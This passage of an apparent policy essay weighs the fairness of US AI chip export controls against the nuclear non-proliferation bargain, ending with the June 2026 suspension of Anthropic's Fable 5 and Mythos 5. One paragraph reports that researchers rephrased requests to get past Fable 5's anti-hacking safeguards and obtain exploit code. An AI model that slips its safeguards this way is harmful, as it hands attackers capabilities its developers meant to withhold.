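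A cost can be proportionate even when it falls on innocent people, provided it prevents a much greater harm. Suppose the controls cost bystanders worldwide $5 billion a year, and the attack that Washington fears would cost $200 billion. The controls break even if they lower the yearly chance of the attack by:

5 ÷ 200 = 2.5 percentage points

A government that expected several such attacks in a decade could well believe that its controls achieve this. If a government could say only that chips might reach China and that China might misuse them, it would have to multiply several uncertain probabilities, and the result could easily be below 2.5 points.

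The calculation must also leave out some benefits. Thomas Hurka argued in "Proportionality in the Morality of War" (2005) that only certain goods can justify the harm a war does. Ending an economic depression, for example, doesn't make a war more proportionate, because nobody may kill people to create jobs. Export controls do much less harm, but the same limit applies. Analysts at CGS International expect the November rule to benefit American cloud companies. In justifying a Malaysian company's loss, Washington can count the protection the rule provides, but not Microsoft's gain.

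The calculation should also include residents of the target countries. A hospital in Shanghai that wants computing power to study tumours has done nothing hostile, but the November rule treats it like any other organisation based in China once it wants to rent more than about 760 H100s. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts, but not medical research. A licence is available in principle, but the hospital's data centre has to apply and wait.

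### Would something milder do?

A milder measure makes exclusion unnecessary only if it works nearly as well. Better cyber defence, for example, would stop many attacks, but a state can improve its defences and restrict chips at the same time. Better defence would be enough on its own only if it removed most of the danger, and nobody can promise that it will do so against the models of 2028.

Chatham House recommends controls in several layers. Governments would limit the computing power that can train powerful models, restrict which queries users can send to a model and how many, and check who accesses frontier systems through the cloud. A hostile user would find it hard to evade all three. Chatham House acknowledges that the layers leave gaps unless governments agree on them.

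The November rule's section on renting already resembles such a layer. It applies above a threshold, exempts a use the Bureau considers harmless, and depends on who the customer is. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by spreading its order over several connected sites. The threshold may be too low and the list of exempt uses too short, but the Bureau can correct both without abandoning the approach.

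The licence requirement for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil is harder to justify as necessary. It is meant to stop chips from being physically diverted, and there are more direct ways to do that. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. The time a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location indicates roughly how far away it is, since a reply from Shenzhen takes measurably longer to reach a server in Johor than one from within Johor. Smugglers may find ways to deceive such a system, as they have deceived inspectors. But licences have the same weakness, because an official who approves an order that looks honest doesn't know where the chips will be a year later.

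The Bureau could reply that location checks are not ready and that smuggling is happening now. This is a fair reason for a temporary licence requirement, but it weakens with each year that Washington could have introduced the checks and didn't.

### Selling chips to China with a tariff

Since January 2026 the US government has been willing to consider allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China, even though it says such chips are dangerous there. Chatham House reports that the Trump administration also put a 25 per cent tariff on them.

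Payment can make some harms acceptable. A factory that pays a tax on each tonne of smoke will emit less, and the money can compensate its neighbours. This works because each tonne does a small, known amount of damage. A 25 per cent surcharge would not make it acceptable to sell smallpox samples to a suspected terrorist. Similarly, if an H200 chip in Shenzhen could help to build a weapon, it could still do so after the buyer had paid the tariff. The higher price might reduce the number of chips sold, and the revenue could in theory pay for cyber defence, but the tariff does not require that use.

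The other conditions do more for security than the payment does. According to the Federal Register (2026), an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before the shipment leaves the United States, and the exporter must list remote users based in eight places, including Iran, Russia and North Korea. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and describe its physical security. A defender can therefore argue that these safeguards, not the payment, make the sale acceptable.

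That defence is partly sound, but some details of the rules are hard to explain by danger alone. A Chinese company that wants an H200 for Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. An H200 that a supplier ships to China directly from Taiwan also faces a presumption of denial, though it is no more powerful than one shipped through California. Part of the reason may be that direct shipment avoids American testing, but it also avoids the tariff that American customs collects.

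The Bureau explains its policy more clearly in the same document, where it says the aim is to keep America's "technological superiority". The conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing power doesn't exceed America's. If the aim is to preserve the gap between the two countries, capping Chinese orders at half of American ones makes sense. The policy is coherent, but it rests on the lead-time argument rather than the claim that such chips are too dangerous for China to have. Anyone who rejects a permanent American lead as a fair aim has no reason to accept this justification.

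The strongest defence of controlled sales is that they keep China dependent on American chips. If Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei loses the customers it needs to improve, and Washington can threaten to stop the supply in a crisis. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* gives both this argument and the critics' reply that American companies might be financing the Chinese AI that will replace their own.

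The effect of selling AI chips to China depends on how many are sold. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sales on that scale would remove the shortage that the export controls created. Selling a few thousand chips would do little harm, but Chinese companies would still have strong reason to buy from Huawei. There may be no amount that meets the policy's two aims of keeping China dependent on American chips and keeping it behind.

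Its defenders must also assume that Huawei is a serious competitor, because otherwise China would stay dependent even if Nvidia sold it nothing. The estimates Feith cites suggest that Huawei is very far from replacing Nvidia. If Huawei does catch up, the case for a complete ban becomes weaker, because Nvidia would lose its Chinese market while China still had enough chips.

Selling chips to make a country dependent works only if that country agrees to buy them. China apparently understood this strategy and refused. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed on 22 April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government wouldn't let companies buy them.

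If the United States wanted other countries to depend on it, renting out computing power would serve that aim better than selling chips, because rented access is easier to cut off. Yet before November 2026, American policy allowed H200 sales under strict conditions and left renting largely unsupervised. The new rule partly corrects this by requiring the Bureau's approval for large rentals.

These inconsistencies don't prove that officials are insincere, because people within a government can disagree. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau's announcement described the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests a dispute between departments. The January policy and the November rule may each reflect the sincere view of the officials who prevailed at the time. But a Malaysian company can't tell an honest disagreement from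 a pretext, and it is harmed equally in either case.

A Malaysian buyer can also point to the January conditions when applying for a licence. If testing, customer checks and guarded buildings can make an H200 acceptable in Shenzhen, they should make one acceptable in Johor, where the worst outcome is that the chip is diverted to Shenzhen. The Bureau has a partial answer, because it knows who holds a chip sold under licence, while smuggled chips go to buyers it would have refused. Stricter checks are also reasonable for the newer chips that companies in Johor want, since Washington does not offer those to China at all. But a Malaysian buyer that accepts the January safeguards has a strong claim to quick approval for the H200 and anything weaker.

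## What must excluded states receive in return?

When a Malaysian data centre admits inspectors, screens its customers and reports where its chips are, it does security work for the United States. Its owner pays for the guards and the paperwork, while much of the protection goes to people in other countries. Reciprocity is the principle that those who ask others for restraint must accept restraint themselves or give something in return. This principle seems to favour the Malaysians, but it can mean three things.

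An excluded state such as Malaysia might ask for the same limits to apply to every state. If Malaysian companies need an inspector's approval to train a large model, then Microsoft should need it too. Malaysia might instead accept unequal limits in exchange for cheap computing power, money or protection. Or it might ask for a fair division of burdens, on the grounds that everyone gains from keeping dangerous AI out of hostile hands and so everyone should bear part of the burden.

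A scheme can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Suppose every country agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The limit would be the same for all of them, but the United States and China would bear nearly all the burden, since no Thai company was about to train such a model. A generous payment to Thailand would still leave its companies under limits that don't apply to American ones.

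The best-known version of the shared-burdens argument is in H. L. A. Hart's "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). Hart argued that people who restrict their own freedom for a joint purpose have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. The United States could use this argument against Malaysia, which also benefits if a hostile army can't get chips. Robert Nozick objected that people can't create such a duty by giving others benefits they never requested. In his example, you don't owe your neighbours a day's work on their public-address system just because you sometimes enjoy it. But even if Hart is right, Malaysia owes no more than a fair share of the burden.

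A rough calculation shows how small that share might be. The bank CIMB's worst case implies a Malaysian loss of about $900 million from the November 2026 rule. Malaysia produces about 0.4 per cent of the world's output and the United States about 26 per cent. If the whole world benefits from the rule and divides this loss in proportion to output, the two countries' shares are:

Malaysia: 0.004 × $900 million ≈ $3.6 million

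United States: 0.26 × $900 million ≈ $234 million

Output is a crude measure of benefit, and Taiwan should perhaps pay extra because it has more to fear from the Chinese army than most countries do. But the rule leaves Malaysia with the whole loss, which no plausible measure of benefit would do.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the fullest attempt so far to give states something in return for accepting unequal limits on a dangerous technology. Its text, which UNODA publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. India first tested a device in 1974, so it does not qualify. Moving the date would require an amendment,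 which any of the five could veto.

The other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for two main promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members that can help others develop it to do so, with particular regard to poorer regions. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

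Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and Article V of the treaty promised this service to states without nuclear weapons at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research and development. The idea proved impractical and nobody ever provided the service, but the pricing rule is still a useful model because it is much more precise than a general promise to share benefits. Under a similar rule for AI, excluded states would pay the cost of running a frontier model but not the cost of training it.

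The treaty is far more exact about what states without nuclear weapons must do than about what the five nuclear states must do. States without weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first members had to begin negotiating inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring them into force within eighteen months of starting negotiations. Article VI calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date" but provides no deadline, inspector or penalty. The five nuclear states admit inspectors only voluntarily. Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, notes that inspectors see only a tiny fraction of these states' facilities, whereas the chemical weapons treaty applies the same ban and inspections to every member.

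States without nuclear weapons originally had one way to enforce the bargain. After 25 years, the members had to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. A fixed period would have kept some pressure on the nuclear states to disarm, but in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Thomas Graham, who led the American effort to secure the indefinite extension, and Douglas Shaw attribute it partly to a shared belief that more nuclear states would make the world less safe (Graham and Shaw 1998). A member can still withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", but few states would endanger their own security to protest slow disarmament.

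The nuclear states have kept part of their promise. The American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000 in 2023. But all five are modernising their forces, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

### The charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognised powers safer. NATO members, Japan and South Korea risked little by having no nuclear weapons of their own, he argued, because American weapons protected them. India lay between China and Pakistan and had no such guarantee. He wrote that India would accept either disarmament or equal security for all states, but not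 a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. He called this division "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and thought the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made it official.

The comparison with apartheid is loose, because the South African government classified people by race and gave them no choice, whereas India was free to stay out of the treaty and did. But Singh was right that the 1967 cutoff shows only which states tested first. It gives no reason to think that China, then in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, was a safer owner of nuclear weapons than Sweden. His alternative also has a problem, because if every state without a protector may arm itself, Pakistan had the same right as India, and it carried out its own tests within three weeks of India's.

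Tannenwald's criticism is more moderate. She thinks states can fairly accept different duties if there is a principled reason for the difference, and under the NPT the reason was that the difference would eventually end. Disarmament could be distant, but it had to be a genuine prospect. Once the nuclear states plan to keep their weapons for good, the treaty becomes a way of managing their privilege, and the other states lose what they bargained for.

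Tannenwald also describes how the promise of peaceful nuclear technology has shrunk. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so Washington has pressed other countries to buy fuel from abroad instead of making it. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment altogether. South Korea, a close US ally, wanted permission to enrich uranium and complained that Japan already had it. To states without nuclear weapons, she writes, this looks like the haves "pulling up the drawbridge behind them". A country that gives up enrichment in return for fuel is in much the same position as one that gives up owning AI chips in return for access to an American cloud.

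According to Tannenwald, this resentment leads even states that support the treaty to refuse stricter inspections, because the extra burden would fall on them, and to show little interest in punishing Iran. Harald Müller, a German arms-control scholar, likewise argues in a commentary on the Hiroshima Report (2013) that members must see the treaty's balance as fair for it to convince them. Much of Tannenwald's evidence is what diplomats said, and diplomats prefer to cite a principle rather than admit that inspections are expensive. She acknowledges that security and economic interests matter too, and that the treaty has survived decades of such complaints.

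### What states without the bomb gain

Christopher Ford, a former American official who worked on nonproliferation, rejects the complaint about unfairness altogether in an essay published by the Hudson Institute. He notes that the Byzantines kept the recipe for Greek fire secret and that apparently nobody made a moral issue of it. Nuclear weapons are different because they could destroy civilisation, but he thinks this makes fairness less important. In his view, an unequal distribution that prevents a nuclear war is better than an equal one that doesn't, and giving the bomb to more countries would be much worse even though it would be fairer.

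Ford makes a good case for keeping the restriction, but he doesn't show that the restricted states are owed nothing. Healthy passengers on a quarantined ship can demand food even though they can't demand to leave. If Tannenwald is even partly right, unfairness also makes states less willing to help enforce the treaty, which increases the danger Ford wants to avoid.

A better defence is that states without the bomb gain security from the treaty themselves. Suppose that having the bomb is worth 4 units to a country, and that a neighbour's bomb costs it 7. The result for each of two neighbours is then:

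Both have the bomb: 4 − 7 = −3

Neither has it: 0

Each of two rival countries would like to be the only one with the bomb, so neither will give it up without assurance that the other will too. Inspections provide that assurance and leave both better off. After years of rival nuclear programmes, Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency in 1991 whose inspectors check both countries.

But in this example Brazil's security comes from Argentina's restraint, not from anything the nuclear powers give up, so the United States can't count Argentina's sacrifice as compensation it has given Brazil. The United States also benefits when neither country has the bomb, so on Hart's principle it should bear some of the burden.

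### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chip controls give excluded states less of this mutual protection. Thailand has little reason to fear a data centre in Malaysia, whereas Argentina had good reason to fear that Brazil would build a nuclear bomb. Thailand does gain if the controls stop a criminal group or a hostile army from building better cyberweapons, but that gain is shared across the world and doesn't make up for the licences that Thai companies in particular have to obtain.

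AI chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe (2024) points out in *Chips for Peace*, although his own proposal borrows from nuclear controls. A country's hospitals, banks and universities do not need a bomb, but they may suffer without chips. Ford's argument that catastrophe outweighs fairness therefore applies to a model that could help design a plague, but hardly to a chip used mostly for customer service.

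AI also has no obvious equivalent of the 1967 test. A nuclear explosion is a definite event, and a bomb from 1967 is still a terrible weapon, whereas a frontier model from 2023 is now ordinary software. If an AI treaty restricted everything beyond today's frontier, it would soon cover models that small companies could train. If the limit rose every year, excluded states would get older technology while the leaders kept the newest. A treaty would have to specify how the limit moves and who decides.

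The excluded states also have much less to bargain with. In 1968 Sweden, West Germany and Japan could probably have built nuclear weapons, so other states had good reason to offer them something for not doing so. Few states today could make a competitive AI chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the goods on the main nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield regards this concentration as an advantage because it makes controls easier to enforce, but it also means that the controlling states can enforce them without offering anything in return.

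Finally, states could choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the UN General Assembly voted on it in June 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, according to the IAEA's published list. Thailand voted in favour. Brazil and India abstained, and Brazil did not join for another thirty years. Thailand and Brazil had no vote on the chip rule of November 2026 and cannot opt out of it.

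### What the proposals for AI would exchange

Several writers have proposed replacing unilateral AI controls with an international agreement. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement copies the export rule of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would not sell large quantities of advanced chips to a country until an International AI Agency had found that it regulated frontier AI properly. The leading states would have to regulate their own developers and sell to any country that met the standard. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, without China, and admits that critics may see an unfair divide like that of the NPT. He replies that the agreement would at least offer excluded states a path to access. That improves on a flat ban, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be fair.

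O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" puts more emphasis on compensation. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. Countries that gain most from AI would owe the others something, such as subsidised use of models, reserved computing power, training or cash. O'Keefe thinks the recipients should take the lead in deciding what they want, since many believe nuclear assistance fell short of what was promised.

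Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, come closer to asking for the same limits. They propose an international organisation that certifies each state's oversight of AI, rather than individual companies or projects. The plan follows the approach of the bodies that set standards for civil aviation and shipping, according to GovAI's short account of it, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. Other states could refuse to buy AI products from an uncertified country or to sell it chips. The United States would need a certificate just as Brazil would, but the penalty for failing would be much heavier for Brazil. Brazil would lose its supply of chips, while the United States would lose some customers who might not be able to manage without its products.

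*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places the heaviest demands on the leading states. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could still use existing AI. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use them.

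| Agreement | What leading states give | What other states give | Who checks | How access or membership can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Peaceful technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament | The bomb | The IAEA, mostly in states without weapons | A member withdraws on three months' notice |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulation at home, and chips for countries that comply | Regulation and chip tracking | An International AI Agency | Members stop selling chips to a country that no longer complies |
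| Chips for Peace | Regulation at home and a share of the benefits | Regulation and help in keeping AI from non-members | A central body, other members and powerful states | Members expel a country, which loses chips and software |
| Certification of states | Oversight that meets a common standard | The same oversight | An International AI Organization | A country loses its certificate and then its trade |
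| US–China draft | Limits on their own training and research | The same limits | Inspectors who track chips and their use | The limits stay until development can continue safely |

The choice of inspector affects how equal any of these schemes would be in practice. O'Keefe expects powerful members to use their intelligence services to catch cheats. That may be realistic, but American spies can learn much more about a Malaysian data centre than Malaysian spies can about one in Texas. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists events that would trigger closer inspection, such as unusual patterns of chip use, missed reports or credible complaints from outsiders. Publishing such triggers would help weaker states, provided a Malaysian complaint could lead to an inspection in the United States.

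Even with good inspectors, the leaders' research would be hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of two well-known models, which found that about half of the new methods behind them needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. No inspector could find every cluster of that size. Scher lists 28 possible remedies, including rewards for whistleblowers and permanent auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors the American nuclear regulator has had at power plants since 1978. Without such measures, an equal limit on computing power would still favour the country with the best researchers, because they could get more out of the same number of chips.

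### Benefits that the giver can take back

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources such as chips, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. The value of each depends in large part on how easily the giver can take it back. Chips are much harder to take back than access to a model. Money falls in between, because a government doesn't have to return profits it has already spent, but future payments may stop.

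The givers prefer benefits that they can withdraw. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips and model parameters it had received. He wants benefits that help the recipient without rewarding it for defecting. But a benefit that the giver can easily withdraw is also a way to control the recipient. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing, and note that a government with geopolitical aims may see coercion as an advantage.

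An international reserve of computing power could reassure both suppliers and recipients. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails, so a supplier can't shut down another country's reactors for political reasons. A computing reserve could protect hospitals and public services in the same way. Recipients wouldn't own the chips and couldn't take them, and no single government could cut off their access. The reserve would need to be in a country that neither the United States nor China could easily pressure, and to have enough chips to keep those services running.

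Excluded states would also benefit from notice before they lose access. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice before a state leaves an agreement on AI limits, because the fastest builders have needed about that long to complete a frontier data centre. The remaining members could then prepare for a new competitor. Finke's proposal is meant to protect the security of the leading states, but similar notice would give a hospital in Jakarta, for example, time to change suppliers.

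Some countries may need no special scheme. Dennis and colleagues observe that leading chatbots are already on sale in most of the world and ordinary trade may spread many of the benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, contrast trade with deliberate transfers such as the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Trade works best for people who can pay and have a reliable internet connection. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that billions of people may otherwise miss out. A state whose citizens can already buy the service has a weaker claim to free access, but it can still ask for compensation if a chip rule damages its industry.

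### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The United States already offers other countries benefits in exchange for cooperation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which American companies assemble packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government selects some of these packages and supports them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Pax Silica, which began in December 2025, is a group of countries that work with the United States to coordinate supply chains from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

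Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) suggests how to tell a fair exchange from leverage. An offer makes someone better off than they would otherwise have been, while a threat makes them worse off if they refuse. A cheap American loan for a data centre in Nairobi is an offer, because Kenya can decline it and lose nothing it had before. But if Washington stops a Taiwanese company from selling servers to Brazil, then licenses the sale in return for Brazilian cooperation, it is making Brazil bargain for the removal of an obstacle Washington created. If the obstacle is justified on security grounds, Washington can fairly ask for safeguards before removing it, but not for lower tariffs or diplomatic support.

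Some advocates of these deals openly want leverage. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended partnerships that would bring Brazil and India "closer into the U.S. orbit", and data centres in the Gulf with safeguards to stop the host countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. A partner could still benefit from such a deal, but it would give up some independence as well as money in exchange for chips, and the deal would be designed to keep it behind the United States.

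Singapore's experience suggests that membership of Pax Silica gives a country little security of access. Singapore signed at the start, yet eleven months later Washington put it under the new licence requirement. The Emirates signed later and get a presumption of approval. Washington may have had good reasons for both decisions, but neither follows from what the two countries agreed to.

ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that Washington must make firmer commitments. It suggests, for example, that the Pentagon could sign a twenty-year contract to buy the output of a Canadian or Australian gallium plant. It also calls for stable immigration rules, so that Asian chipmakers investing in the United States can rely on bringing in skilled workers. A comparable commitment to Singapore would be a guaranteed quantity of chips each year, which Washington could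 reduce only for published security reasons. Such terms would make Pax Silica a fair exchange, whereas Singapore has so far received mostly goodwill for the commitments it made about its supply chains.

### What the controlling states have given up themselves

The United States has accepted few binding limits on its own frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

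These promises may make AI safer for foreigners too, but they aren't equivalent to what Washington asks of others. American companies risk only embarrassment if they break the accord, whereas a Malaysian company can lose its supplies for breaking the chip rule. The published terms also give foreign governments no part in choosing the auditor or reading the results. California has a binding law, in force since January 2026, that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how powerful a model may be.

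The United States and China have also begun to talk to each other about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, which would benefit everyone, but it commits neither government to build less. In the two months after the announcement, both governments moved to restrict other countries rather than themselves. China proposed a licence requirement for exporting its best models, and the United States extended its controls on chips.

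China presents itself as more generous than the United States. According to NIPP, an American security think tank, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 to promote shared technology and common rules. The United States was then publicly committed to winning the AI race. China's draft export controls of October 2026 make its offer less convincing. A country joining the organisation to get Chinese models would want to know whether membership guaranteed an export licence.

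If the United States restrained itself unilaterally, China might not follow. That is a good reason to make American limits conditional on Chinese ones, as the draft agreement on superintelligence does, but it does little to justify offering the other 190 or so states no restraint at all. Washington could, for example, promise not to use its best models to break into the civilian networks of any country that accepts its chip rules. This promise would barely weaken its position against China, though outsiders would find it hard to verify.

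### Does reciprocity reward threats?

If states receive compensation for restraint, the ones that look most dangerous will get the most. In 1994 the United States and its partners promised North Korea two nuclear reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil for freezing its plutonium programme. Botswana, which had never tried to build a bomb, received no comparable benefits. The agreement with North Korea collapsed in 2002, and the country tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

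India's case may have set a worse example. India stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons, yet the United States agreed in 2005 to resume nuclear trade with it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed largely in response to India's first test, exempted India from its export rules. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but could keep its bombs and make more. Tannenwald reports that Pakistan asked for the same treatment and, when it didn't get it, blocked negotiations on ending the production of bomb material. States that had kept the rules could reasonably conclude that India had done better by refusing them.

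American chip policy shows a similar pattern. Washington delayed one of its rules after China threatened to withhold rare earths, but gave Malaysia no concession for telling its data centres to comply. An excluded state that studied these cases would look for something it could withhold.

G. A. Cohen's kidnapper example helps explain what is wrong with paying for threats. A kidnapper can truthfully say that children should be with their parents and that this child will be returned only if the parents pay. The parents may be wise to pay, but the kidnapper has no claim to the money because he created the problem. Similarly, it may be prudent to pay a state that threatens to build a dangerous cyberweapon, but fairness doesn't require it. The same reasoning applies to the controlling states. The United States can't describe its decision not to attack Brazilian hospitals as a favour that Brazil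 must repay.

The objection therefore applies to payments that depend on how much damage a state could do, but not to compensation for giving up something harmless. A Thai company that abandons an ordinary data centre because it can't get a licence was threatening nobody, and it makes a sacrifice for other people's security. A fair scheme would base payments on such losses and offer the same terms to every state that accepts the limits, however weak it is. Article IV of the NPT is fair in this respect because it promises peaceful technology to Botswana as well as to Sweden. Powerful states will still extract extra concessions in private, but the scheme wouldn't give states a new reason to become dangerous.

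### Can payment make a permanent hierarchy fair?

Some critics would reject even a generous, well-designed payment if the inequality were permanent. They think money can replace a state's lost income without making it an equal. Similarly, a citizen who sold her right to vote for a good pension would be comfortable, but she would have no say in how her country was run, and those who did might cut her pension.

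A lasting inequality can still be fair. Iceland has no army and has relied on American protection since 1951. Few people think this wrongs Iceland, because it chose the arrangement, has a vote in NATO and could leave. Brazil might similarly prefer to rent computing power permanently and spend its money on schools. A permanent difference in how many chips two countries own can be fair if the country with fewer has other suppliers or a secure contract, and could change its mind.

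A permanent difference in authority is harder to justify. If one state permanently controls who may buy chips, it also decides whether to keep compensating those who may not. Egypt's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, whom Tannenwald quotes, said that states in his region felt they had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". They had already given up nuclear weapons, and no court could make the nuclear powers disarm. Excluded states that accepted a permanent chip regime would also have made their concession without any way to enforce the promise they received in return. The controlling state would gain more from breaking that promise if it had promised more compensation.

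So the critics are right about permanent authority, though not about every permanent inequality. A chip agreement could avoid creating permanent authority by expiring. Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he examined sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when the limits can safely be relaxed. If excluded states had a vote in that organisation, and the controls lapsed unless it renewed them, the controlling states would have to keep their promises if they wanted the controls renewed.

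## Does restricting finished models need a different justification from restricting chips?

Governments can negotiate slowly over chips because data centres keep the chips they already have in the meantime. But most users of a frontier model can lose access immediately, because it runs on the developer's servers. In June 2026, a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

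### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 is for the general public and blocks requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

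On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. News Times (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, because American law can treat giving someone controlled technology as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who consider the order the first use of export controls against access to a running model.

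Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. He gave Anthropic no specific evidence. The company later tried the task from Amazon's report on eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so outsiders should check that result. If it is right, Chinese intelligence officers could already get the same help from a Chinese model. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for his evidence and whether he had held other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

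Even with good evidence, nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. Anyone, including an American criminal, could have typed the requests that Amazon's researchers found. The weakness was also in Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Anthropic protected Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who could use it. Lutnick may have used export law simply because it was the power he had. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a transparent process. Such a law could restrict an unsafe model for all users, regardless of nationality.

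On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the partners were American. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

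Accounts of the last step differ because access to Mythos 5 depended on Anthropic as well as the government. The government lifted its restriction on both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of that day, under which a licence is "no longer required" to export either model or to share it with foreigners in the United States. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, and Anthropic restored it only to a set of American organisations while it continued to discuss foreign partners with the government. Anthropic added to the confusion by announcing on 1 July that access to both models "is now restored".

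A British hospital without Mythos 5 in July was therefore waiting for a company to select it, and no longer for a licence. The US government apparently still had a say in the talks that preceded selection. Not being selected is harder to challenge than a refused licence, because no official has to issue a decision.

### What changes when a state controls a service

Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a hosted model's parameters never leave the United States. Foreign customers can use the model without possessing it, which gives the controlling state a milder option that it doesn't have with chips.

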